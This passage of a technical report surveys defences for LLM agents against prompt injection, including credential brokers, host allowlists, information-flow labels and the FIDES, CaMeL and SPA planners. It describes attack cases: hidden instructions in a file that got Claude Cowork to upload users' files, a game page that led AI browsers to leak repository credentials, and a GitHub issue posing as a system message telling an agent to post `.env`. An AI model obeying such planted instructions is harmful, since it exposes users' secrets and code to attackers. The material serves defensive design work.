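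### Limiting where traffic can go

A broker protects the token, but an agent with open internet access could still send out anything else it has read. Designers therefore also restrict outgoing traffic to a list of approved hosts. OpenAI's hosted containers have no outside network access by default. An administrator lists the domains the organisation allows, and a developer can narrow that list for a particular task. NVIDIA describes a sandbox that also ties each approved host to particular programs, so a tool approved for one service cannot contact another.

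The network limits need matching limits on files. As Anthropic explains in *Beyond permission prompts*, an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any private key it found on the computer. If its file access were also unrestricted, limiting the network wouldn't be enough, because the agent could change the system around it and escape those limits.

A host that looks safe can still receive stolen data. Claude Cowork's list of approved hosts had to include Anthropic's own server, since the product cannot work without it. Outside researchers placed a malicious file in the user's working folder, with hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

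Anthropic now treats each entry on such a list as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent every function the host offers. For labeling purposes, the destination in that incident was therefore the attacker's account, not the server's address. Anthropic changed the filter to accept only requests that carry the session's own token, so a key planted by an attacker no longer works.

The filter may also get the address wrong. By default, Anthropic's open-source sandbox relies on the host name that a program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so code in the sandbox could name an approved host and reach a different one. Closing this gap requires a filter that decrypts the traffic, and decryption adds the same complexity here as it does for a broker.

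A fixed list works well for a build agent, which may need only the library's documentation site, a package store and the company's own servers, but it works poorly for a research agent because nobody can predict which sites it will need. The Frontier Model Forum describes a looser limit for such agents, which stops them from automatically fetching any address that is not already publicly indexed. This prevents an attacker from receiving data through an address made up for one victim.

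### Browsing without a login

Browsers have long handled credentials much as a broker does. When a user logs in to a site, the browser stores a small piece of data called a cookie and attaches it to later requests to that site. A model that controls the browser can open every page the cookie unlocks without needing to see the cookie.

LayerX, a browser-security company, exploited this in tests of five AI browsers and one browser extension. Its researchers built a web page with a game that led the agents to treat the usual rules as suspended. All six then copied login credentials from a private code repository that the user's browser could open and sent them to the attacker. The tests used a harmless file in a controlled environment.

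LayerX said that OpenAI had fixed the flaw in its browser and that Anthropic's attempted fix had failed, according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026). Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and three smaller companies did not respond.

The agents broke Bell-LaPadula's no-write-down rule when they gave the credentials to the attacker. They had already broken Biba's rule against invoking a more trusted subject, because they made requests in the user's name while under a stranger's influence. Hiding the cookie from the model would not have prevented the theft, since the stolen credentials were in the text of a page that the cookie unlocked. A broker therefore has to limit both where a token is sent and what it can be used to read.

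A logged-out session removes the problem because the agent cannot open the private page. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers offer a mode in which the agent acts without access to the user's credentials. University of Washington researchers found conditions for attacks in several AI browsers and concluded that browsers that gave agents fewer permissions were generally safer. The drawback is that a logged-out agent cannot do anything that needs an account, but this does not affect the build agent, because the documentation page is public.

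LayerX recommends two milder measures for agents that do need accounts. The browser should ask the user before the agent reads from a logged-in site, and the user should be able to limit what the agent can reach in each session.

### The confused deputy

A broker stops the agent from reading the token, but instructions on a web page can still cause the agent to use it. Suppose the documentation page contains an instruction to add a hidden line to the code and release the result. The agent edits the code and asks the broker to deploy it. The request goes to the right service, and the broker attaches the token. Customers then run the attacker's code even though nobody stole the token.

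Norm Hardy described this kind of failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a system directory. A user told it to save debugging output under the name of the billing file in that directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. The compiler was acting as the user's deputy, but it used its own authority when it should have used the user's.

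A web page has no authority over the deployment service, but the agent can exercise some through the broker. Biba's rules would prevent this because they forbid any call from an untrusted agent to a trusted broker. A broker that accepts the call enforces the Bell-LaPadula half of the combined policy but not the Biba half. dvergr's documentation acknowledges the remaining risk, which it calls "use-not-read".

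The broker cannot easily detect the misuse, because it can check the destination, branch and type of request but not whether the idea for a line of code came from the engineer or the web page. The logs are not much help afterwards either. Anthropic notes that once a poisoned tool result has steered an agent into leaking data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. A deployment prompted by a web page would look the same.

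Narrow permissions can limit the damage. If the broker lets the agent write only to a separate repair branch, the company can label that branch (untrusted, secret), and Biba allows an untrusted agent to write there. The code reaches customers only when someone moves it to production. For this to work, the build system must not run code from the repair branch with access to production credentials. Moving the code to production is still a flow from untrusted to trusted, so the company still needs an exception to Biba's rules, but the exception now comes later, at a defined step.

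### Secrets the model has to read

A broker can protect a token because the agent needs only the access the token grants and doesn't have to read the token itself. Other secrets are useful only if the model can read them. A support agent needs the customer's record to answer a question about an order, and an email assistant has to read messages to summarise them. The Claude Cowork leak exposed secrets of this kind, the files the agent was there to work on, while the user's credentials were in a store the agent could not reach.

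The build agent has the same problem with the private source code. It has to read the code to repair it, so the agent becomes secret even if the token stays with the broker, and is then no longer allowed to fetch the documentation page.

The agent could fetch the page first. The code around it would then switch off outside requests and give it access to the repository. But the agent would then be labelled (untrusted, secret), so it could write its repair only to an untrusted place such as the repair branch.

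## Labelling data and tracking the labels while the agent runs

To repair the build, the agent has to read a public documentation page and the company's private code, and a broker can't read either for the model. Ordinary software can instead record where each piece of data came from, keep a running label for the context, and compare that label with the destination before each tool call. A planted instruction may still lead the model to propose something harmful, but the labels and the comparison are outside the model, so text on a web page can't change them.

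### Labels for sources and destinations

When each label has two values, the designer decides for every source whether an outsider could have shaped the data and whether anyone is forbidden to see it. The designer also decides, for each destination, who can observe what arrives there and whether a call could do harm if an outsider steered it. Costa and colleagues call a tool call that could do such harm *consequential*.

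The tool that fetches the data is usually the best place to label it, because the tool's code has the details of where the data came from. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes such labels in GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Files and issues from a public repository carry the label (untrusted, public), and those from a private repository carry (trusted, private), where "private" means what this report calls secret.

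That rule is easy to apply, but it uses only two of the four possible labels. It labels a customer's bug report as trusted if an employee pastes it into a private repository, and the company's own release notes as untrusted if they are in a public one.

Many tools provide no labels. For these, Microsoft suggests using the hints that MCP lets a tool's author supply, such as whether the tool only reads and whether it deals with the outside world. Results would count as untrusted if the tool deals with the outside world, and as private if it requires a login. The hints can also determine where data may be sent. A tool that only reads from a closed system could always run, but one that only reads and contacts the outside world could run only if all its arguments were public. This second rule guards against leaking private data in a web address. The scheme depends on the tool's author filling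 in the hints correctly.

### Lists of readers and writers

A confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data, instead of just marking it as secret. Someone may read a combination of two sources only if they may read both, so the join of two reader lists is their intersection.

Microsoft gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales figures, and another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but may not see them yet. Any reply the agent writes after reading both emails has the label

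{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the agent may not send it to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the intersection would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

Integrity labels can list the people who might have written the data. Anyone who could have changed either source could have influenced the combination, so the join of two writer lists is their union. Suppose Ana and Ben can edit the company's build script, and Ben and Carla can edit its test settings. A repair plan based on both files has the label

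{Ana, Ben} ∪ {Ben, Carla} = {Ana, Ben, Carla}.

If the company lets only Ana and Ben influence releases, the agent may not release anything based on this plan. The documentation page's list is effectively "anyone", and taking its union with other lists cannot shorten it.

Two-value labels let the agent copy the deployment token into the repository. Reader lists prevent this, but they also block harmless work. If only two release engineers may read the token, the agent's label shrinks to those two as soon as the agent reads the token. The agent then can't change the repository at all, because the rest of the staff would see the change. This is one more reason to leave the token with a broker.

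A destination's list must also be current. Microsoft's sample policy for a chat channel looks up the channel's members when the agent tries to post. If the agent composed the message in an untrusted context and some members are not on the message's reader list, the policy shows the user a prompt naming those members.

### The basic label-tracking planner

Costa and colleagues add labels to an ordinary agent loop. Their basic planner works like this:

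1. The context starts with the label of the developer's instructions and the user's request, normally (trusted, public).
2. The model reads the context and produces an output. The output inherits the label of the whole context, because the software can't tell which parts of it the model used.
3. If the output is a tool call, the choice of tool and every argument carry that label.
4. The software applies two checks to the call and stops the run if the call fails either of them.
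5. The tool runs. Its result carries the join of the call's labels and the labels of everything the tool may have read. Anything the tool writes gets the same label.
6. The software adds the result to the context, whose label becomes the join of its old label and the result's. The loop then returns to step 2.

The *trusted-action check* applies to consequential calls. A call passes if the decision to make it and any arguments that matter came only from trusted data. In the basic planner, the decision and the arguments share one label, so a call passes only if everything in the context is trusted.

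The *permitted-flow check* applies to calls that send data somewhere. A call passes if everyone who can observe the destination may see the data sent. With reader lists, the condition for each argument is

observers(destination) ⊆ readers(argument).

The next table shows a run of the build agent in which the token stays at the broker. The last three rows are alternatives, each starting from the context as it stands after the second row.

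| Proposed call | Context before the call | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the documentation page | (trusted, public) | Allowed. The context becomes (untrusted, public). |
| Read the private code | (untrusted, public) | Allowed, if the designer does not treat reading code as consequential. The context becomes (untrusted, secret). |
| Fetch a second documentation page | (untrusted, secret) | Fails the permitted-flow check. |
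| Change the production repository | (untrusted, secret) | Fails the trusted-action check. |
| Write to a separate repair branch | (untrusted, secret) | Allowed, if only staff can read the branch and nothing runs from it. |

In the second row, the result of reading the code is untrusted even though the company wrote every line, because the page may have influenced which file the agent opened. An attacker could benefit from steering the agent to an outdated or misleading file.

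Step 5 also covers the agent's saved notes, as long as the storage keeps each file's label for later sessions.

The planner treats every output as if everything in the context could have affected it, so it doesn't depend on how the model works internally. It does depend on the context being the model's only input. If a provider's system carried information from one request to the next, the labels would not account for it. Costa and colleagues' security proof also assumes that the model is deterministic, meaning that the same context always produces the same output.

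### A planted instruction in a public issue

In May 2026 Microsoft added experimental label tracking, based on Costa and colleagues' work, to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), demonstrates the feature on an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. The agent has four separate tools for reading an issue, reading a file, writing a file and posting a public comment.

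An attacker opens an issue about a build that fails on Apple computers. It looks like an ordinary bug report, except for a last paragraph that imitates a system message. This paragraph tells the agent that the user has approved access to the repository's secrets, and that it should read `.env`, a file in which developers often keep passwords, and post the contents as a reply. The attack then unfolds as follows:

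1. The agent reads the issue, which carries the label (untrusted, public). The context becomes untrusted.
2. The model reads the full text, including the planted paragraph. By default the framework would keep untrusted text out of the main model's sight, but the example turns this setting off.
3. Suppose the model obeys and opens `.env`. The framework allows it. The contents carry the label (trusted, private), so the context becomes (untrusted, private).
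4. The model tries to post the contents. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the call. With the settings in the example, the user sees a request for approval that names the tool and the label responsible.

The comment fails the permitted-flow check. If the planted paragraph had told the agent to overwrite a file, the call would have failed the trusted-action check, because the developer has set the file-writing tool to reject calls from untrusted contexts.

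Microsoft's announcement is inconsistent about when the framework blocks the comment. According to one passage, the framework refuses to post while any untrusted content is in scope. The agent could then never reply to an outsider's issue after reading it, even if it hadn't opened a secret file. But in the announcement's code, the comment tool has only a confidentiality limit, and the setting that refuses untrusted contexts is on the file-writing tool.

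Microsoft's documentation matches the code. Its step-by-step account attributes the block to the private context. In that account, the file-reading tool runs in an untrusted context although, like the comment tool, it has no integrity setting. So in the documented example, untrusted content alone does not block the comment. However, one documented option is a list of tools that may run "even when the context is untrusted". This suggests that other tools may not, yet the example's list includes neither the comment tool nor the file-reading tool. A designer should therefore set the integrity rule explicitly for every tool and test it.

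The difference matters because a harmful comment need not contain a secret. Instructions in an issue could lead the agent to post a link to a malicious download, and a confidentiality limit would allow it. A company worried about this can also block the comment tool when the context is untrusted, but then every reply to an outsider would need approval.

Even though the attack is blocked, the model has opened `.env`, so the agent needs approval to post any comment for the rest of the run, including the harmless reply it was meant to write.

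### Missing and misleading labels

In the May announcement, Microsoft warns that a tool the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, the most permissive values. If that tool fetches web pages, an instruction planted in one enters the context as trusted data and can pass both checks.

Microsoft asked developers whether a stricter default would be better, and now documents one that treats unlabelled tool output as untrusted and public. Microsoft describes this default as failing closed, but it does so only for integrity. "Public" is still the permissive value for confidentiality, so if a developer forgets to label a tool that returns the deployment token, the agent can send the token out in a web request. A default of (untrusted, secret) would be cautious about both integrity and confidentiality, but a few unlabelled tools would then stop the agent from doing most of its work.

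The documentation also describes a fallback in which an unlabelled tool's result inherits the labels of its inputs. This is reasonable for a tool that only transforms its input, such as one that shortens text, but wrong for a web fetcher, because a trusted address can return an untrusted page.

Developers can run the framework in a trial mode that tracks labels without blocking anything, then check the log for calls it would have refused. This reveals labels that are too strict. Missing or overly permissive labels cause no refusals, so to find them someone has to go through the tools one by one and ask what each could return.

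Even a carefully chosen label can be wrong. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that tests of a different tracking system turned up text that counted as trusted because the user had written it, but that may have contained a planted instruction. The system did not track it. The paper also describes how two tools can together remove a label. If one tool is allowed to send private messages and another returns sent messages as public data, an agent can send a secret to its own user and read it back from the list of sent messages, where it is now labelled public.

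Correct labels also cause problems when one label covers too much. In the Agent Framework, one untrusted issue marks the rest of the run as untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it. An agent that sorts 20 issues, 19 of them from employees, can't write a file for any of the employees once it has read the outsider's report. Microsoft is considering labels for single messages and labels that relax when the software condenses old context. The second idea looks risky because a page can still influence the agent after its text is gone.

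A single label on a tool result hides differences between its fields. In the example, the tool for reading issues returns the title, text and author's name under one label. Zhong and colleagues point out that anyone can put instructions in an email's subject or body, but the sender's address has a strict format and might count as trusted. The tool that reads files similarly marks every file as private, though Microsoft's documentation has a higher confidentiality level, "user identity", for credentials. A tool that accepts private data could therefore copy the passwords from `.env` into an internal store.

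Costa and colleagues let a tool label each field of a structured result separately, and Microsoft's proposal for MCP does the same. But if the software puts the whole result into the context, the basic planner joins all the labels into one. Separate labels help only if the software keeps some fields away from the model or can establish which fields influenced a particular call.

### Selecting the messages that matter

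Most outputs depend on only part of the context. When the build agent asks for a second documentation page, it may need the first page but not the private code. If the software could find the messages that an output depends on, it could join only their labels.

One way to find them is to try different subsets of the context and see which still produce a similar answer. Zhong and colleagues estimate that an earlier method of this kind needs 16 to 64 additional model calls with a typical set of labels. Their own system, RTBAS, makes the selection in one pass:

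1. A *screener* examines the whole context and picks the messages that seem relevant to the next output.
2. The software joins the labels of these messages.
3. It blanks out every message whose data may not flow to that joined label.
4. The model reads what remains and proposes a tool call.
5. The software compares the joined label with the label that the tool accepts. If data may not flow from one to the other, it asks the user for permission.
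6. The tool's result carries the join of its own label and the label from step 2.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that receives the context in numbered pieces and names the ones that matter. The other uses attention scores, which measure how strongly a model draws on each part of its input when it produces a word. The agent drafts its next output, and a small open model estimates how much the draft depends on each piece of context. The agent then writes the output again with the unneeded context blanked out. The method uses an open model because it needs access to internal weights, which commercial providers don't offer.

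Attention scores alone would be a poor basis for security. In recorded agent runs, 74 to 86 per cent of the scores for irrelevant data were below 0.2, on a scale up to 1, but so were 14 per cent of the scores for relevant data in runs with GPT-4o and 44 per cent in runs with Claude. A screener that used 0.2 as its cut-off would therefore often miss relevant data.

The blanking in step 3 is designed to make such mistakes harmless. If the screener overlooks the documentation page, its untrusted label stays out of the join, but the page is also removed from the model's input, so it can't influence the output directly. If the screener picks too many messages, the user gets unnecessary permission requests. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a screener's errors can make the agent less useful but can't compromise security.

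Labelling the model's output according to only the data the screener passes on is almost right, but it misses the effect of untrusted text on the screener. The screener reads the whole context, including any planted instructions, and chooses what the model will see. An attacker might persuade it that a confidential warning about a file is irrelevant. The model would then act without the warning, and its output could be labelled trusted even though untrusted text had affected it. An attacker can do much less this way than with a direct instruction to the model.

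To be useful, RTBAS assumes that the model's outputs usually depend on a small part of the context and that the model still works well when other parts are missing. Its security depends on the labels, as the basic planner's does, and it treats unlabelled text as trusted and public.

For the build agent, RTBAS removes one of the two conflicts. When the agent requests a second documentation page, the software can hide the private code so the request passes the permitted-flow check. The change to the production repository is still a problem. If the screener selects the documentation page, the change is untrusted and needs the user's permission; otherwise, the model has to write the repair without the documentation.

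### Checking each part of a call

The trusted-action check can be more selective if it treats each part of a tool call separately. Costa and colleagues give the example of a message-sending tool, where the decision to send and the recipient must come from trusted data but the text of the message may come from a web search. This distinction has no effect in the basic planner, because the model produces the whole call at once and every part gets the same label. The software has to get the parts from different sources, for instance by keeping untrusted text in variables that the model can pass on without reading.

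*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) takes this approach further. For example, an agent may reasonably learn which file failed from a build log that an outsider could have influenced. But the log should not determine which tool the agent calls, mark a change as approved or cause the agent to make the change twice. Checking the call's format would not catch any of this, since an approval field set to "yes" looks the same whoever set it.

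Santos-Grueiro's system requires separate authority for three things:

- **Arguments.** Every argument that can change the outcome must come from trusted data or from a *typed release*. This is a narrow value, such as a file path, that trusted code has validated for use in one particular argument. A path released for the file to be edited can't also name a package to install.
- **Effects.** A patch or a shell command does more than fill in a field, so trusted code works out exactly what it would do and authorises only that. For a patch, the authorisation covers the version of the repository it applies to and the contents of each file before and after. It does not carry over to another version.
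- **The call itself.** The system issues a permission that the agent can use once, so untrusted text can't trigger, repeat or schedule an action.

A gate in front of the tool ties all three to a single record of the proposed action. If anything in the action changes after the checks, the record no longer matches and the gate refuses the call. The gate also refuses any field that the designer has not classified, which is the opposite of the default in Microsoft's May announcement. Text without authority, such as a quoted line from the log, may still go into a comment. It stays untrusted, and any agent that later reads the comment must treat it that way.

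The system tracks what influenced a value rather than where its text came from. If a web page led the agent to pick a tool, that choice is untrusted, even if the tool's name came from the company's own approved list. Influence is hard to trace when a model has read everything at once, and the method for tracing it depends on how much control the company has over the model.

If the company runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, it can generate each sensitive argument separately. The model receives only trusted data and the releases allowed for that argument, and starts without any stored computation from earlier text. Some faster variants keep the untrusted text but block the model's attention to it while it writes the argument. The simplest of these is weaker because the untrusted text may already have influenced something the model wrote earlier, and the argument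 can draw on that. Santos-Grueiro treats separate generation as the standard that the faster methods have to meet.

A company that uses a commercial model over the internet can't inspect or change how the model processes its input, but it can divide the work into separate steps. One step reads the untrusted text and extracts values in fixed formats, and another writes each sensitive argument without access to that text. The company can show what it sent to the provider at each step, but it has to assume that nothing else affected the answer inside the provider's system.

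Both versions also require every action with a side effect to pass through the gate. If the agent can edit a file through a program that bypasses the gate, the checks don't apply to that edit.

For the build agent, this narrows the problem with the production repository, because the documentation page can't choose the repository, approve the change or trigger a release. The page can still influence the patch, so the trusted code that authorises the patch has to check whether its effect is acceptable. Santos-Grueiro's version rejects patches that touch forbidden files, switch off automated tests or write secrets, among other things. He notes that a patch can pass every check and still be wrong. A well-hidden back door in an ordinary source file could therefore get through.

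The system covers only integrity. Even if every sensitive argument is properly authorised, an agent that has read the private code could quote it in a public comment, so the company still needs reader labels and a check that each data flow is permitted.

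## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads the page

A planner that tracks labels becomes untrusted as soon as a web page enters its context, and every later tool call inherits the untrusted label. A designer can avoid this by splitting the agent so that one model plans the work and calls the tools without reading any untrusted text, while another model reads that text.

### The dual-model pattern

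*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed an early version of this split. A *privileged model* takes the user's request, plans the work and may call tools. A *quarantined model* reads untrusted text and has no tools, because Willison assumes that an attacker could take it over at any moment. The *controller*, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and carries data between the models.

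If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the work goes like this:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it under the name `$VAR1`.
2. The controller stores the text without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller replaces the name with the text and passes it to the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and reports that it is ready.
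5. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The privileged model handles only the names. An instruction planted in the email may spoil the summary, but it never reaches a model that can call tools. The privileged model must not see the summary either, because an attacker may get the quarantined model to repeat the instruction in it.

In Biba's terms, the agent is now two subjects with different labels. The privileged model stays trusted, and the quarantined model takes the label of whatever it reads. The controller handles both kinds of data and has to keep them apart, so it is an exempt subject, like the credential broker. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", partly because one programming mistake could let untrusted text reach the privileged model and undo the protection.

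The pattern also has a gap that doesn't depend on any mistake. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding it. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address. An instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address, so the assistant sends the document to the attacker even though every tool call was one the user wanted.

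*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a similar failure with private notes. A quarantined model with access to the notes drafts a reply to an email, a planted instruction leads it to quote them, and the plan sends the reply. This sends private data to an outsider, which Bell-LaPadula forbids, whereas in Bob's case untrusted data chose the recipient, which Biba's rules forbid. The 2023 pattern puts no labels on its variables, so it can't detect either violation.

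### How FIDES hides data in variables

Costa and colleagues combine the split with label tracking in a planner called FIDES. It extends their basic planner, in which every tool result goes straight into the context. FIDES first checks what the result would do to the context's label:

1. A tool returns a result, with a label on the whole or on each field.
2. The software compares each label with the label of the context. If data may flow from the first to the second, the value enters the context as usual.
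3. Otherwise, the software stores the value and its label in a new variable and puts only the variable's name in the context. The context's label doesn't change.
4. The model proposes the next tool call. Each argument is either something the model writes itself or the name of a variable.
5. The software replaces the names with the stored values, applies the trusted-action and permitted-flow checks, and runs the tool if the call passes.

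Under the test in step 2, FIDES hides a value *v* exactly when label(*v*) cannot flow to label(context). In a (trusted, public) context, it hides everything that is untrusted or secret. If the context is already untrusted, it shows the planner a public web page, because the page can't raise the label further.

Willison's pattern keeps all untrusted content from the privileged model, but FIDES hides only what would restrict later calls. For example, if the designer trusts senders' addresses, the planner might see them in a list of emails, with variable names replacing the subjects and bodies. A name such as `#read_emails_0.subject` shows which tool and field the value came from. When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, they hid values only for integrity reasons and relied on the checks to protect confidentiality.

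The choice of tool and the arguments can have different labels, unlike in the basic planner, so a trusted decision to call a tool can include untrusted data in the arguments.

The planner has two ways to use a hidden value besides passing it on. It can *inspect* the variable that holds it, which puts the contents into the context and raises the context's label. It can also send a quarantined model a question that includes the variable. The answer goes into another variable, labelled with the join of the context's label and the labels of all variables in the question.

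### Which calls stay trusted

Costa and colleagues illustrate this with two requests. One is to read the top three emails and forward them to someone on Slack. The basic planner becomes untrusted when it reads the emails, so its Slack message fails the trusted-action check.

FIDES makes the same two calls but keeps the emails in a variable, so the planner writes `message=#read_emails_0` without seeing the text. The user's request determined both the decision to send and the recipient, so both are trusted, and the call passes if the designer allows the message itself to be untrusted. The permitted-flow check still applies to the stored emails, and the software blocks the message unless the recipient is allowed to read all of them.

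The other request is to summarise the three emails and send the summary. Somebody has to read them this time. If the planner inspects the variable, its context becomes untrusted and it can no longer send. If it uses the quarantined model, all three calls remain trusted:

| Call | Label of the decision | Data in the call |
|---|---|---|
| Read three emails | trusted | The number of emails is trusted. |
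| Ask the quarantined model for a summary | trusted | The question is trusted, but the emails are untrusted. |
| Send the summary | trusted | The recipient is trusted, but the summary is untrusted. |

An instruction in one of the emails could still make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which the agent would send to the right person at the right time. A designer can prevent this by requiring the message text to be trusted as well, but then the agent can't send summaries of untrusted emails.

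### CaMeL writes the whole program first

Debenedetti and colleagues at DeepMind found the gap in Willison's pattern, and *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) presents their answer, a system called CaMeL. Its privileged model sees only the user's request and turns it into a complete program, written in a restricted form of Python, before any tool has returned data.

Willison's example is a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a meeting reminder. The program fetches the email, asks a quarantined model for an address in a fixed format, and sends the reminder to that address. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and records how each value was made, so it can identify the address as text from the email that a stranger may have written.

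CaMeL tags values with *capabilities*, which record where the data came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy for that tool. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of CaMeL, describes the policies as Python functions that examine the call and the tags, then return a decision and a reason. In the paper's example, fetching an email is always allowed, but sending one requires a trusted recipient. If the user's policies don't already treat the address as trusted, the system can ask the user to approve it. This closes the gap in the Bob example but interrupts the user.

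These policies can express more than a comparison of two labels can. However, *SPA* points out that security then depends on someone writing every tool's policy correctly and completely. A lattice applies the same rule everywhere, though a designer still has to label each tool.

The record also has to cover decisions, because a program that sends a harmless message only when a secret has a certain value still reveals something about the secret. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that tags that follow only the data are not enough for every plan that branches this way. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to prevent this leak by also tagging values according to the conditions they depend on.

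Separating the models also has a privacy benefit. The company that hosts the privileged model receives the user's request but none of the data the tools return. The quarantined model has a simpler task, so it may be small enough to run on the user's own computer. Under Bell-LaPadula, sending private text to a hosted model is a write to that host, and running the quarantined model locally avoids this write for the data the tools return.

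### When the plan is fixed and what the planner learns

FIDES and CaMeL both keep untrusted text away from the planner, but they differ in how much the planner can adapt.

| | FIDES | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| When the planner decides | It chooses one call at a time, after each result. | It writes the whole program before any tool runs. |
| What it learns from tools | It sees data that doesn't raise its label, and it may inspect the rest. | It sees none of the returned values. |
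| How the agent reacts to a result | The planner chooses another call. | The interpreter follows a branch already in the program. |

A FIDES planner that receives a trusted list of project files can read the names and choose one, whereas a CaMeL program has to contain instructions for choosing before anyone knows what the list contains. But a CaMeL planner can't reduce its own permissions during the task. A FIDES planner can inspect an untrusted variable it didn't need and then no longer be allowed to finish the task, which happened in some of Costa and colleagues' tests.

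Writing the whole program in advance becomes harder when the agent's environment is unpredictable. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner never sees the screen, so its program has to allow for possibilities such as a cookie notice, a missing button or a browser that is already open. CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, averaged about five tool calls and four branches. The programs for computer use contained about 41 calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of each program consisted of fallback steps that never ran.

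### SPA checks the plan and keeps the labels

Both designs check calls while the agent runs, so a check may stop the agent halfway through a task. *SPA* describes a system that also writes a complete plan first but checks the whole plan before running any of it. It also deals with a problem that arises between tasks.

Suppose that on Monday a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice and remember the details. An attacker has planted an instruction and their own bank account number in the invoice. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay yesterday's invoice. If the planner reads the stored invoice, the instruction can affect Tuesday's plan. If it doesn't, it may not know that the invoice exists.

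SPA solves this by splitting each stored result into a value, a label and a description. The description states the value's format and meaning, why the agent produced it and which request it came from. On Tuesday, the planner sees only the description, which is enough for it to write a plan that retrieves the invoice and passes the account number to the payment tool. The planner does not see the number or the instruction.

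The planner writes its plan in a small language with six kinds of step. A plan can retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, show something to the user, choose between two branches, or repeat steps for each item in a list. The language has no arithmetic and no way to combine pieces of text, so ordinary software can trace where every argument comes from.

The software then works out the label of each value in the plan. At a branch, it checks both alternatives because either could run. Every step inside them inherits the label of the data that decides the branch. If an untrusted page determines whether the agent makes a payment, the payment is untrusted even when the amount and the recipient are trusted.

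In the invoice example, the account number kept its untrusted label overnight. If the payment tool requires trusted input, the software rejects the plan and makes no payment. The planner doesn't get another try, because an attacker could use the reason for the refusal to influence it. CaMeL is less strict. Its interpreter runs inside a retry loop that its information tracking doesn't cover, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026).

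SPA's check is also coarser than the one in FIDES because each tool has one minimum integrity level for all its inputs. A designer can't require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message, so the Slack tool in the email examples would have to accept untrusted data in every argument or in none. The SPA paper suggests separate requirements for each argument as future work.

Passing work from one agent to another creates the same problem as passing it from one day to the next. If one CaMeL agent delegates a task to another, it may write a value from a web page into the instructions, and the second agent's planner then reads that value as a trusted request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) proposes an interpreter that forces such values into a separate list of variables, which the second planner can use by name but cannot read.

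### Letting the reader use tools

A quarantined model has no tools, which is safe but often more restrictive than the labels require. For example, a model that has read only public web pages is labeled (untrusted, public), and the combined rules would let it request another page.

*Language-Based Agent Control* uses this freedom. The developer and the agent both write code in Haskell, whose type system can restrict what a program can do. Software checks each program the agent writes before running it. In one example, an agent may add entries to a bibliography only if they come from a particular database. The function that writes to the file accepts only values of a special type, and only the function that queries the database can create them. The agent may sort and filter the entries, but a program that invents an entry fails the check.

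The system adds floating labels for information flow and checks them while the program runs. The main agent can start a sub-agent inside an isolated block. When the sub-agent reads untrusted data, its own label changes, but the main agent's label stays the same. When the sub-agent finishes, the main agent receives the result as a sealed value with a label. It can pass the value to a tool that accepts sealed values, or open it and take on the label. In the paper's example, a sub-agent writes a chat message that the main agent sends without reading.

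Up to this point, the block works like a FIDES variable combined with a quarantined model. Unlike the quarantined model, the sub-agent keeps its tools, and each tool checks the sub-agent's current label before it acts. A sub-agent reading documentation could follow links by itself, but a tool that requires trusted input would reject its calls.

Garby and colleagues also argue that a permanent division into two models is unnecessary. In their programming language, an agent can copy its conversation, use the copy to read something, and then discard it. The returned value carries a label, so the program can control when to isolate a piece of work.

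Both designs depend more on correct labels than the dual-model pattern does. If a developer forgets to restrict a tool, a sub-agent that an attacker controls can call it, whereas a quarantined model has no tools. A model without tools is therefore safer for a task that needs only one page.

### The build agent with two models

FIDES suits the build repair because the planner can respond to trusted results as they arrive. Suppose the token stays with the broker, the engineer's request names the failing file and the documentation pages, and the software hides both secret and untrusted data.

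| Call | What the software stores | Planner's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the documentation page | `#page`, (untrusted, public) | (trusted, public) |
| Read the failing source file | `#code`, (trusted, secret) | (trusted, public) |
| Fetch another documentation page | `#page2`, (untrusted, public) | (trusted, public) |
| Ask the quarantined model for a repair based on all three | `#patch`, (untrusted, secret) | (trusted, public) |
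| Write `#patch` to the repair branch | a confirmation, (untrusted, secret) | (trusted, public) |

With the basic planner, the request for another page failed because the agent had already read private code. Here it succeeds, because the planner has seen only the name `#code` and has nothing secret to put in the address. If the second page's address were itself in a variable, whether the request succeeded would depend on how the agent had obtained that address. A link extracted from `#page` alone is public and can go into a web request, but one that the quarantined model chose after reading `#code` is secret and can't.

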